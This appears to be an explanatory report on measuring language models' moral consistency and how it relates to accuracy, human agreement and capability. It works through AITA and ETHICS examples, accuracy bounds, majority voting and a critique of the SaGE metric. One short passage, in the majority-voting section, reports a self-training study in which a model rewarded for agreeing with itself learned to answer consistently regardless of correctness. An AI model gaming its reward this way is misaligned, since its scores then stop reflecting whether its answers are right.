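# How the moral consistency of language models relates to accuracy, human agreement and capability

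## What the four scores measure

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give moral verdicts, and researchers score the models in several ways. Moral consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same verdict when somebody repeats or rewords a question. Accuracy is the share of a model's verdicts that match the answers a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) counts as correct. Human agreement is how closely a model's verdicts match those of a group of people. Capability is general ability, which researchers estimate without asking moral questions.

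### One dilemma, asked many times

"Am I the Asshole" (AITA) is a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and other users judge who was at fault. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reprints a post by a woman whose 18-year-old sister had asked her to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception. The sister has social anxiety, and the shop kept the pills locked up, so the buyer had to speak to an employee. The woman told her sister to go in herself. Users choose one of five verdicts: "you're the asshole" (the poster is at fault), "not the asshole" (the other party is), "everyone sucks here" (both are), "no assholes here" (neither is), or a request for more information.

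Resampling consistency is how often a model gives the same verdict when asked the identical question repeatedly. Suppose someone gives a model this post ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and it answers "not the asshole" eight times and "no assholes here" twice. (The post is real, but the ten answers are invented.) The answers can differ because a model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely option, so each score applies to a model at a particular temperature.

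A consistency percentage means little unless one knows how it was calculated, because the same ten answers can produce different scores. In the example, the most common verdict came up in 80% of the runs, but two of the ten runs drawn at random would match 64% of the time (29 of 45 possible pairs). *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports how often three runs out of three agree, which would happen about 52% of the time for a model with an 80–20 split. It also uses normalised entropy, a measure of scatter that is 0 when every run gives the same verdict, 1 when the runs spread evenly over all five verdicts, and 0.31 in the example.

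Rewording the post tests something else. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, who worked on factual questions, defined consistency as behaviour that stays the same when the input changes but its meaning does not. Applied to moral verdicts, this is paraphrase consistency. Say the woman's post now exists in four wordings: the original, a close paraphrase, a version without forum slang that ends "Am I at fault?", and a third-person version about "the main person" and their sister. The model answers "not the asshole" to the first three and "you're the asshole" to the third-person version. Four wordings make six pairs, and the verdicts match in three of them, so paraphrase consistency is 50%. In general, for *n* wordings,

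paraphrase consistency = (number of matching pairs) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

When answers are free text rather than fixed verdicts, researchers measure how similar two answers are instead of whether they match, as *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) does. Other researchers compare each rewording only with the original. By that measure, the model kept its verdict in two of three cases, so its flip rate is one third.

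The paraphrase score has two problems. A model might change its verdict even when asked the same question again, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva first run the original dilemma three times and use the most common verdict as the baseline. Whether a rewording preserves the meaning is also a matter of judgment. Two reviewers checked 100 of their altered dilemmas and found the core conflict intact in every one, but a reader may still feel less sympathy for "the main person" than for "I". Other tests make more superficial changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, swap the labels on two options, or replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses ten pairs of wordings with yes-or-no verdicts, so a single flip changes a model's score by ten points.

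A verdict that one model repeats across nearly all resamples or paraphrases of a question is a steady verdict.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement percentages are high for any model that gives almost everything the same verdict. For example, a model might judge 100 dilemmas twice, answer "not the asshole" to 90 of them in each run, and give the same verdict both times in 84 cases. That is only slightly more than the 82 or so matches expected by chance from two unrelated runs that each use that verdict 90% of the time.

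Krippendorff's alpha removes this advantage. It compares the disagreement actually observed, *Dₒ*, with the disagreement one would expect by chance given how often each verdict occurs, *Dₑ*:

α = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*.

In the example, the two runs disagree in 16% of cases, compared with the 18% expected by chance, so alpha is about 0.1. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a value below 0 means systematic disagreement. Social scientists commonly trust human-coded data when alpha is at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

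Two alphas from the same paper can measure different things, because the formula is the same whoever gives the verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compute alpha over repeated runs of one model, which measures resampling consistency, and between a model and the forum's users, which measures human agreement.

### Accuracy and the people behind the labels

Scoring a verdict as right or wrong requires a reference verdict, the answer that counts as correct. On AITA, the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) sets the official ruling, which was "you're the asshole" for the woman outside the shop. The model in the example usually said "not the asshole", which would not match the ruling even if the model had said it ten times out of ten.

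Accuracy on a moral benchmark is the share of a model's verdicts that match the reference labels, which nearly always come from people. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a survey of 45 datasets, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) distinguish normative ethics, which studies what makes an act right or wrong, from descriptive ethics, which studies how people judge. Labels gathered from the public are descriptive. A model with 95% accuracy gave the same label as the annotators in 95% of cases, but the score doesn't measure whether the annotators were right.

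Three collections of human judgments matter most here, and their labels arose in different ways.

ETHICS is a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, paid online workers to write short scenarios, had other workers relabel them, and discarded those on which the workers disagreed. They took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They deliberately left out ambiguous dilemmas. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. The annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When Indian annotators took the commonsense test, they matched its labels 93.9% of the time, so the labels depend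 somewhat on who supplied them, even for questions chosen to be uncontroversial. For justice, duties and virtues, a model gets credit only if it classifies every example in a group of related ones correctly.

AITA data consist of the forum's posts and users' verdicts on them. *Scruples* (2020) collects 32,766 of these anecdotes with 626,714 judgments, and counts every judgment, whereas other datasets keep only the winning one. The median anecdote has eight judgments, so one more vote noticeably shifts the tally for a typical post. Clausen and colleagues caution that Reddit's users are disproportionately young men in North America.

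The Moral Machine is an online game about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. In a typical scenario, the car either drives on and kills three elderly people who are crossing against a red light, or swerves into a barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside. Players choose the outcome they prefer, and no scenario has a correct answer. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They varied nine factors, such as age, species and the number of lives, and estimated how much each one changes the probability that players spare a character. Averaged over everything else in the scenarios, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old.

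Clausen and colleagues found that most of the 45 datasets trace back to ETHICS, *Scruples* or Social-Chem-101, which all draw mainly on Reddit posts and paid online workers. Several benchmarks with different names may therefore measure agreement with much the same people.

### Matching a majority or matching a spread

Accuracy compares a model's answers with one right answer per question. Human agreement can also use a single answer, the verdict most people gave, or it can use the full distribution of people's answers. This choice matters a good deal on AITA but hardly at all on ETHICS, which excludes questions on which people split.

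Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compare spreads. For each dilemma they take the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable, ask the model the same question as many times as there were human judgments, and record the absolute difference between the two shares:

Δ = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model runs answering "acceptable"|.

A Δ of 0 is a perfect match. They also record how united people were, from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity).

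On a contested question, a model cannot score perfectly on both resampling consistency and human agreement as measured by Δ. If 60% of people say "acceptable" to a dilemma, a model that says "acceptable" every time agrees with the majority and has perfect resampling consistency, but its Δ is 0.4. A model that says "acceptable" in six runs out of ten has a Δ of 0 because it matches the human split, but any two of its runs agree only about half the time. The conflict arises because the method infers the model's view of public opinion from its repeated answers. A model that always replied "about 60% of people would accept this" would be consistent and would also describe the split correctly.

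The Moral Machine has no verdict on each question for a model to match, so its agreement score needs a different calculation. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gives a model thousands of crash scenarios, estimates the same nine preference strengths that the game measures in people, and calculates the straight-line distance between the two sets. A smaller distance means closer agreement. A model can also be too uniform on this measure. If it always spares the younger party, while people only tend to, its preference for youth is stronger than theirs and the distance grows.

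### Capability

No single test measures general ability, so studies use proxies. One is parameter count, the number of values in a model that training adjusts. The models in Takemoto's study range from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, and Takemoto used estimates for models whose developers do not publish the figure. Larger models have usually also been trained with more computing power and newer methods, so either may partly explain a trend with size. The other common proxy is a model's score on benchmarks unrelated to morals, such as mathematics or general knowledge. This score is closer to what people mean by ability, but it depends on the choice of benchmarks.

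### Comparing models and comparing questions

Consistency and agreement with people can be compared across models or within one model. The between-model relation is whether models with higher consistency also have higher accuracy or human agreement. The within-model relation is whether the questions a model answers consistently are also the ones it answers in line with people.

The invented results below show that the answers can conflict. Three models each answer four yes-or-no questions ten times. Each cell shows how many runs gave the model's more common verdict and whether that verdict matches the reference.

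| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Resampling consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, match | 7, match | 7, match | 6, mismatch | 70% | 75% |
| B | 9, match | 9, match | 7, mismatch | 7, mismatch | 80% | 50% |
| C | 10, match | 9, mismatch | 9, mismatch | 8, mismatch | 90% | 25% |

Accuracy falls as consistency rises across the three models (last two columns), so the between-model relation is negative. Within each model, the matches are more consistent than the mismatches, so the within-model relation is positive. Scoring every run separately, instead of each model's more common verdict, gives accuracies of 65%, 60% and 35% and doesn't change the models' order.

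Such a table can have ordinary causes. Some questions are easy, and every model answers them consistently and as people do. Model C's training may also have left it with consistent verdicts that most people reject. Someone choosing among the three models needs the between-model relation, and here the most consistent model would be the wrong choice. Someone who already uses model C needs the within-model relation to decide which of its verdicts to double-check. A study of ten models and a thousand dilemmas also has only ten data points for the between-model relation, but a thousand per model for the within-model relation.

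### The question and three views

The question is whether models that repeat their moral verdicts also give the verdicts people give, and whether more capable models do both better. Bonagiri and colleagues hold that consistency and accuracy are separate problems, so a good score on one is not evidence of a good score on the other. A rival view is that the two improve together as models become more capable. Clausen and colleagues recommend judging models by their consistency and certainty. On that view, consistency is the better measure where people have no agreed answer for a model to match.

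## How far a consistency score limits accuracy

If a model gives opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them must differ from the reference verdict, so a model that often contradicts itself cannot be very accurate. Perfect consistency is compatible with any level of accuracy, because a model can repeat wrong verdicts as easily as right ones.

### The range of accuracy that a score allows

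Let *p* be the chance that a model gives the reference verdict on a question. The model's accuracy *A*, with one run per question, is the average of *p* over all the questions. Two runs on the same question both give the reference verdict with probability *p*², and both give the opposite verdict with probability (1 − *p*)². Pairwise consistency *C*, the chance that two runs match, is therefore the average of *p*² + (1 − *p*)² over the questions.

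The link between *C* and *A* is easier to see in terms of the distance between *p* and one half:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)².

It follows that (*p* − ½)² has an average of (2*C* − 1)/4. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so (*A* − ½)² is at most (2*C* − 1)/4. Taking square roots gives the limits:

(1 − √(2*C* − 1))/2 ≤ *A* ≤ (1 + √(2*C* − 1))/2.

Suppose two runs match 82% of the time. Then 2*C* − 1 is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and accuracy lies between 0.10 and 0.90. Both ends of this range are possible, because a model with *p* = 0.9 on every question has a consistency of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and so does a model with *p* = 0.1.

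| Pairwise consistency | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The range is symmetrical because the calculation of *C* never uses the answer key. If someone reversed every label in the key, an accuracy of 0.90 would become 0.10 and the consistency score would stay the same.

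Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves an equivalent result for yes-or-no tasks in general: two runs of a model with accuracy *A* can disagree at a rate of at most 2*A*(1 − *A*). The runs of a model that is 90% accurate must therefore match at least 82% of the time, and 95% accuracy requires 90.5%. A model can meet this requirement and still be inaccurate. In one of Liu's tests, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether a sentence answers a question, and its two runs disagreed on only about 0.6% of the examples. That rate alone is compatible with any accuracy from 0.3% to 99.7%.

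In practice, too, a model can be highly consistent without doing its task well. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) describes a small language model trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The model labelled every pair "equivalent" and so scored 100% on consistency. Human annotators in the same study were also highly consistent, but they were less accurate than the models on several tasks.

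Consistency limits accuracy much more tightly if we assume that the model leans towards the reference verdict on every question, so that *p* is never below one half. Accuracy is then at least *C*, and a consistency of 0.82 means an accuracy between 0.82 and 0.90. If the model leans the wrong way on a share *w* of the questions, accuracy is only guaranteed to be at least *C* − *w*. How much a consistency score reveals about accuracy therefore depends on how often the model leans the wrong way, which we need reference verdicts to measure.

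The limits assume that runs are independent and that *p* stays the same from run to run. They also apply to paraphrase consistency if every run draws its wording at random from the same large pool. The rule is simpler for a score based on the most common verdict, as in the earlier table of three models. With yes-or-no verdicts, a model that scores 90% can have a single-run accuracy anywhere from 10% to 90%. Model C scored 90% and had a single-run accuracy of 35%.

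### What majority voting changes

One way to steady a model is to ask it the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer. With 15 samples and two possible verdicts, the vote gives the reference verdict if at least eight samples do. The probability of that is the sum, for *k* from 8 to 15, of

(15 choose *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁻ᵏ.

A majority vote of 15 samples is correct about 79% of the time on a question with *p* = 0.6, and about 21% of the time on one with *p* = 0.4. On either question, two single runs match 52% of the time, while two separate votes of 15 match about 66% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model more consistent on both questions but more accurate only on the first. As the number of samples grows, the chance of a correct vote approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if it is below.

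On a benchmark with equal numbers of the two kinds of question, accuracy would be 50% before and after voting. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) showed that with other mixtures, accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of calls increases. Suppose 40% of the questions have *p* = 0.9 and the rest have *p* = 0.45. Accuracy is 63% for a single run, about 64% for a vote of three and about 61% for a vote of 15, and it falls towards 40% as more samples are added, even though consistency rises at every step.

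Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting does harm on 198 graduate-level science questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting greatly raised the chance of a correct answer on a few questions. The questions were very hard for both models, so voting would probably do harm less often with a stronger model or an easier test.

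The upper limit on accuracy applies only to single answers, and a majority vote can be more accurate. A model that gives the right answer with probability *p* = 0.6 on every question matches itself just 52% of the time, but its majority verdict over enough samples is almost always right. A model with a low consistency score may therefore still favour the right answer on nearly every question. Liu found a smaller effect of this kind with two small models. Phi-4-mini, at a high temperature that makes answers vary more, trailed Llama 3.1-8B at a low temperature by 0.86 percentage points on single answers but led by 1.04 points after a vote of five.

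Training can also raise consistency, with the same risk. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Accuracy improved for a time. Then the model's reward for agreement jumped and its accuracy on separate test questions collapsed, because it had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

### Two steady models that disagree

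Comparing two models can reveal errors that neither model's consistency score would. If two perfectly consistent models give different verdicts on a share *d* of yes-or-no questions, then on each of those questions exactly one model matches the reference verdict, whatever that verdict is. Their error rates therefore add up to at least *d*, and their average error rate is at least *d*/2.

If the models disagree on 30% of questions, their average error is at least 15%. One model could be perfect and the other wrong 30% of the time, or both could be wrong 15% of the time. The true figure is higher if they share mistakes. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) gives the exact relation for yes-or-no classifiers, which in these terms is

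average error = *d*/2 + share of questions on which both are wrong.

Anyone can measure *d* without labels, but calculating the last term requires an answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out the resulting asymmetry: two experts who disagree anywhere cannot both be fully correct, but complete agreement does not rule out any level of accuracy.

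The same reasoning applies to two runs of one model. If they disagree on 18% of questions, the model's error rate is at least 9%. The square-root formula raises this minimum to 10% because it also includes the questions that both runs get wrong by chance.

Courts have a similar problem, since nobody has an undisputed list of correct rulings. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, studied what disagreement among judges implies about their errors. In one example, two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way. When a third judge joins them and decides every case correctly, the court becomes less consistent, but its error rate falls. Similarly, discarding whichever model disagrees with the others could remove the most accurate one.

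### When the human labels are noisy

So far only the model's verdicts have varied, but people also change some of their moral verdicts when asked again, and they differ from one another. Test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with measurement error in psychological tests, has a formula that covers noise on both sides. It applies to correlations, for instance between a model's ratings of how wrong various acts are and people's ratings of the same acts. Reliability, in this theory, is the correlation one would expect between a set of scores and an equivalent repeat of the measurement. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, states the formula and credits it to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

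observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

The observed correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, because the true correlation cannot exceed 1. If the model's ratings have a reliability of 0.9 and the human ratings 0.6, the ceiling is √0.54, or about 0.73. Making the model perfectly reliable would raise the ceiling only to about 0.77, and raising it further would require more reliable human ratings. A model with a correlation of 0.7 may therefore be much closer to people's underlying judgments than that figure suggests. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) applies such a ceiling to language models that predict subjective human ratings.

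Reliability in this sense is stricter than consistency. A model that gives every act the same rating is perfectly consistent, but its ratings cannot correlate with anything because they do not vary.

Averaging over more people makes labels more reliable. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimated the reliability of crowdworkers' ratings of the coherence of news summaries at 0.49 for one worker and 0.83 for the average of five. For a perfectly reliable model, using the average raises the ceiling on its correlation with the labels from 0.70 to 0.91. Researchers sometimes divide an observed correlation by its ceiling to estimate what it would be without noise, but the result depends heavily on the reliability estimate. In *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, an observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.96 with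 one published reliability estimate and 0.83 with another.

Labels that name a verdict also limit the score a model can reach. *Scruples* estimated the best possible score on its Reddit anecdotes by considering a classifier that is given the exact split of the community's likely votes on each one and always picks the most likely verdict. This classifier would be perfectly consistent, but its estimated macro F1, which weights all five verdicts equally and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.707. On simpler questions, which ask which of two actions is less ethical, the estimate was 0.846. A model can therefore score below 1 on such data without having misjudged anything.

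### More than two verdicts

Many moral tests offer more than two verdicts, and AITA has five. The upper limit on accuracy is looser when there are more verdicts. With two verdicts, a consistency of 0.50 forces accuracy to be exactly 50%, but with five it allows up to about 69%, because the remaining 31% can be spread over the other four verdicts. With five verdicts, there is no lower limit on accuracy when consistency is 0.25 or more. For example, a model that splits its answers 90–10 between two wrong verdicts has a consistency of 0.82 and an accuracy of zero. The *d*/2 bound still holds, because two different verdicts cannot both match one reference verdict, although both can now be wrong.

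Voting changes more, because the reference verdict then needs only more support than any other verdict, not a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a correct answer with *p* = 0.3 can still win if the wrong answers are scattered. If the correct verdict on an AITA post had that probability and each of the four wrong verdicts had a probability of 0.175, a large enough vote would settle on the correct one. If one wrong verdict had a probability of 0.5, the vote would settle on that instead. AITA has five possible verdicts but may be closer to the two-verdict case, because in a sample of the *Scruples* data about 84% of people's individual judgments blamed either the poster alone or the other party alone.

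### No single answer key

A deeper difficulty is that *p* is defined only if each question has one reference verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) discusses rating tasks in which an item is ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle, so more than one answer may be correct. Many moral dilemmas are like this. A consistent model then has a different accuracy under each answer key but the same consistency score.

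A model's measured accuracy can depend on whose labels it is compared with, even when those labels are reliable. Narayanan compared one model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was about 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, although both panels' average ratings were reliable. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's did. The cause of the gap is unclear, because the study covers one dataset and only the experts saw each other's scores before a second round of rating. Whatever the cause, correcting for noise could not have shown which panel the model should match, since both were reliable.

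The *d*/2 bound also weakens when some questions have no single right answer, because the models may disagree on exactly those questions. If a share *u* of the questions is of this kind, the average error is at least (*d* − *u*)/2, or zero if *u* exceeds *d*. For example, two steady models that disagree on 30% of questions have an average error of at least 15% if every question has a single right answer, and at least 5% if a fifth of them do not.

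Fischman did a similar calculation with 2,593 asylum cases from the New York Immigration Court in 2003, all brought by Chinese applicants. One judge ruled for the applicant in 89% of cases and another in 2%, although the court assigned cases more or less at random. If every case had one legally correct outcome, the judges must have decided at least 20% of them wrongly. If a fifth of the cases had no single correct outcome, the minimum falls to 10%, and it reaches zero only if at least 84% of the cases had no single correct outcome. We can't tell from the rulings how many cases did have one. Similarly, when two models disagree about a moral dilemma, we can't tell from their verdicts whether it has a single correct answer.

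## The view that consistency and accuracy are separate

Consistency and accuracy can vary independently in principle, but only tests can show whether they do in real models. Bonagiri and colleagues first claimed that they do, after testing eleven models on reworded moral questions and concluding that accuracy and consistency "are independent problems". In the master's thesis *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Bonagiri (2025) called consistency "orthogonal to accuracy" and argued that it doesn't depend on a model's size either.

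Consistency and accuracy could plausibly be separate. A model may have memorised widely accepted moral principles and score well on an accuracy benchmark with only one wording of each question, yet fail to apply those principles when the same conflict is described in unfamiliar words.

"Independent" can mean that high consistency does not guarantee high accuracy, which follows from the limits derived earlier. It can also mean that the two scores are statistically unrelated across models, so that knowing one does not help predict the other. This stronger claim needs data, and Bonagiri and colleagues' data depend on SaGE (Semantic Graph Entropy), a consistency score they developed.

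### From a moral question to a SaGE score

Bonagiri and colleagues drew 10,000 questions at random from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of 38,000 moral exchanges between people and chatbots. An open model, Vicuna-13B, wrote five paraphrases of each question, and an automatic filter kept those that were close in meaning but different in wording. Eleven models then answered the paraphrases: five sizes of Meta's OPT, two sizes of Llama 2, Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The two GPT models answered only a tenth of the paraphrases because of usage limits. The Moral Consistency Corpus consists of the questions, the answers and a rule drawn from each answer.

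Two answers can differ in length and tone but rest on the same principle. SaGE therefore uses a language model to summarize each answer as a "rule of thumb", a short general judgment about right and wrong, and then compares these rules. In one of the examples that show the model how to do this, the question is when it is worth fighting a losing battle, the answer is that it never is, and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win."

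A second program turns each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the sentences are unrelated. SaGE combines the similarities among all the rules for a question into one number, then averages these numbers over all questions to get the model's score.

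To check the method, annotators judged whether pairs of answers to 500 of the questions meant the same thing. They agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.868). SaGE correlated with their judgments at 0.59 when it compared rules and at 0.56 when it compared the answers directly, while BERTScore, an older measure of similarity in meaning, reached 0.53 at best. SaGE therefore tracks human judgments loosely, since a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about 35% of the variation.

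A language model writes the rules, and Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that it may do so inconsistently, which would lower the score of even a perfectly consistent model. A model can also raise its score by giving bland answers. If it answered every question with the same platitude, the rules for its answers would be almost identical.

### A problem with the printed formula

SaGE should be 1 when all the rules for a question are identical. The formula in the paper does not give that result. For *n* rules, let *pᵢ* be the sum of rule *i*'s similarities to all the rules, itself included, divided by the total for all rules. Let λ be that total divided by *n*(*n* − 1). The paper then defines

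*I* = λ × Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

SaGE = 1 − *I*/log *n*.

With five identical rules, every similarity is 1 and every *pᵢ* is one fifth, so the sum is −log 5, λ is 25/20, or 1.25, and SaGE is 2.25. The equation for *I* omits the minus sign that entropy normally has in front of the sum. Restoring it makes the score −0.25, or 0 if λ leaves out each rule's similarity to itself. It also reverses the scale, because five unrelated rules would then score higher, at 0.75. Bonagiri's thesis reprints the same equations.

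The published scores must come from some other calculation. The printed formula cannot give a value below 1 when the similarities are positive, yet the published averages run from 0.146 to 0.681. A likely candidate appears in an early version of the work, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models*, which uses cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) in place of similarity:

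score = 1 − average distance × entropy.

Identical rules have an average distance of 0, so they correctly score 1. If we also divide the entropy by log *n*, as the later paper does, the score is close to an average similarity. For example, if four rules are identical and a fifth is unrelated to them, the average distance between rules is 0.4 and the entropy is 86% of its maximum. The score is then about 0.66, compared with an average similarity of 0.60.

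The error probably doesn't reverse the results, since the published scores rise and fall roughly in line with BERTScore and agree in direction with the annotators' judgments, but it does make the size of the scores hard to interpret. The highest score, 0.681, is an average similarity, so it doesn't show that even the best models are inconsistent more than 30% of the time, as Bonagiri's thesis concludes. In the early version, even the paraphrased questions, which were supposed to have the same meaning, scored only 0.860 against one another.

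### The results on moral questions

Among the OPT models, consistency rose steadily with size. On rules, SaGE rose from 0.252 for the 125-million-parameter model to 0.318 for the 13-billion-parameter model. BERTScore also rose, from 0.352 to 0.408, so the trend does not depend on the doubtful formula.

GPT-4 did not fit the pattern, scoring 0.438 on rules, below GPT-3.5's 0.478, and 0.641 on answers, below GPT-3.5's 0.681. Bonagiri relies on this comparison in a thesis to argue that more capable models are not reliably more consistent. However, in the early version of the paper, GPT-4 is the most consistent model. The two versions have the same BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore figures for these models (the first two measure overlap in wording) and the same SaGE scores on answers, but with the model names swapped. One version has presumably mislabelled the models, and we can't tell which from the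 figures alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4 was less consistent than GPT-3.5.

Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B scored 0.575 and 0.563 on rules, higher than either GPT model under either labelling, which is a better argument against a simple link with size. However, the order of models with close scores depends on the set-up. Falcon-7B scored slightly higher than Llama-2-13B in the early version, which used ten paraphrases per question, and slightly lower in the later one.

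Bonagiri and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5 on 500 questions. As the temperature rose, models became less consistent when answering the identical question five times, but their consistency across five paraphrases hardly changed. Most of the variation across paraphrases must therefore come from the wording rather than random sampling. A model at temperature 0 can give the same answer every time it sees the identical question and still change its answer when the question is rephrased. This is good evidence that consistency across repeats and consistency across paraphrases are separate, but it doesn't show how either relates to accuracy.

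### Supplying a rule

If models are inconsistent because they apply a different principle each time, giving them a principle should help. Bonagiri and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 on 500 hand-picked questions, prompting it to keep in mind a rule of thumb that a person had written for each question. Its SaGE score rose from 0.438 to 0.548.

The size of the gain is uncertain. In the paper's main results, the starting SaGE score of 0.438 belongs to GPT-4, but the other three starting scores match those of GPT-3.5. If the correct baseline is GPT-3.5's SaGE score of 0.478, the gain was 0.07 instead of 0.11.

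The experiment compared the answers only with one another and didn't check whether they got better, so a bad rule could have raised the consistency score as much as a good one. Some increase was also likely because all five prompts for a question now contained the same sentence, which the model could echo. The result shows that GPT-3.5 could follow an instruction across paraphrases, but it isn't evidence for or against the idea that more consistent models are more accurate.

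### Nine models and a missing correlation

The evidence that consistency and accuracy are statistically independent comes from two other benchmarks, because the Moral Consistency Corpus has no reference verdicts to score accuracy against. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. In HellaSwag, a model has to pick which of four continuations of a short text makes sense, and Bonagiri and colleagues used 1,000 of its items. Neither benchmark tests moral judgment. Bonagiri and colleagues left out the GPT models, compared SaGE with accuracy across the remaining nine, and reported no significant correlation.

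| Model | SaGE, moral rules | SaGE, TruthfulQA | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | SaGE, HellaSwag | Accuracy, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.252 | 0.258 | 0.357 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.268 | 0.258 | 0.260 | 0.162 | 0.537 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.284 | 0.282 | 0.374 | 0.151 | 0.614 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.290 | 0.285 | 0.351 | 0.156 | 0.687 |
| OPT-13B | 0.318 | 0.315 | 0.341 | 0.146 | 0.712 |
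| Mistral-7B | 0.407 | 0.421 | 0.567 | 0.529 | 0.756 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.343 | 0.289 | 0.781 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.786 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.374 | 0.520 | 0.819 |

The paper prints no correlation coefficients, so the ones here were calculated for this report from these scores. Pearson's *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relation, is about 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on HellaSwag. With nine models, *r* must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither correlation is significant, as the paper says.

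With only nine models, a correlation can easily miss that threshold even when there is a real relation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.80 on TruthfulQA and from −0.07 to 0.91 on HellaSwag, so both intervals include zero as well as a strong positive relation. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine models would find a significant result only about a quarter of the time. It would take about 29 models to find one four times out of five.

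The HellaSwag result also depends on a single model. Without OPT-125M, the correlation rises to 0.74, above the significance threshold of 0.71 for eight models. This doesn't establish a link, because dropping models one at a time gives several chances to find a significant result. The nine models come from only four families, and models in the same family share much of their training, so they amount to fewer than nine independent cases.

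Another difficulty is that the positive correlation on HellaSwag comes almost entirely from the gap between two groups. The four newer models are both more consistent and more accurate than the five OPT models. Neither group shows a meaningful positive correlation on its own, with −0.81 among the OPT models and 0.08 among the other four. Unlike the OPT models, the newer models had all been trained to follow instructions. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) found that such training is associated with higher consistency, so it could explain part of the gap.

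TruthfulQA has a different problem. Its questions invite common mistakes, so a model is likely to lean towards the wrong answer on many of them. When it does, becoming more consistent makes it less accurate. A weak correlation on TruthfulQA is therefore unsurprising, and it may not carry over to a benchmark such as ETHICS, which leaves out questions on which people disagree. On general benchmarks, the correlation can even change direction with model size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured a correlation of −0.51 among smaller models and 0.79 among larger ones.

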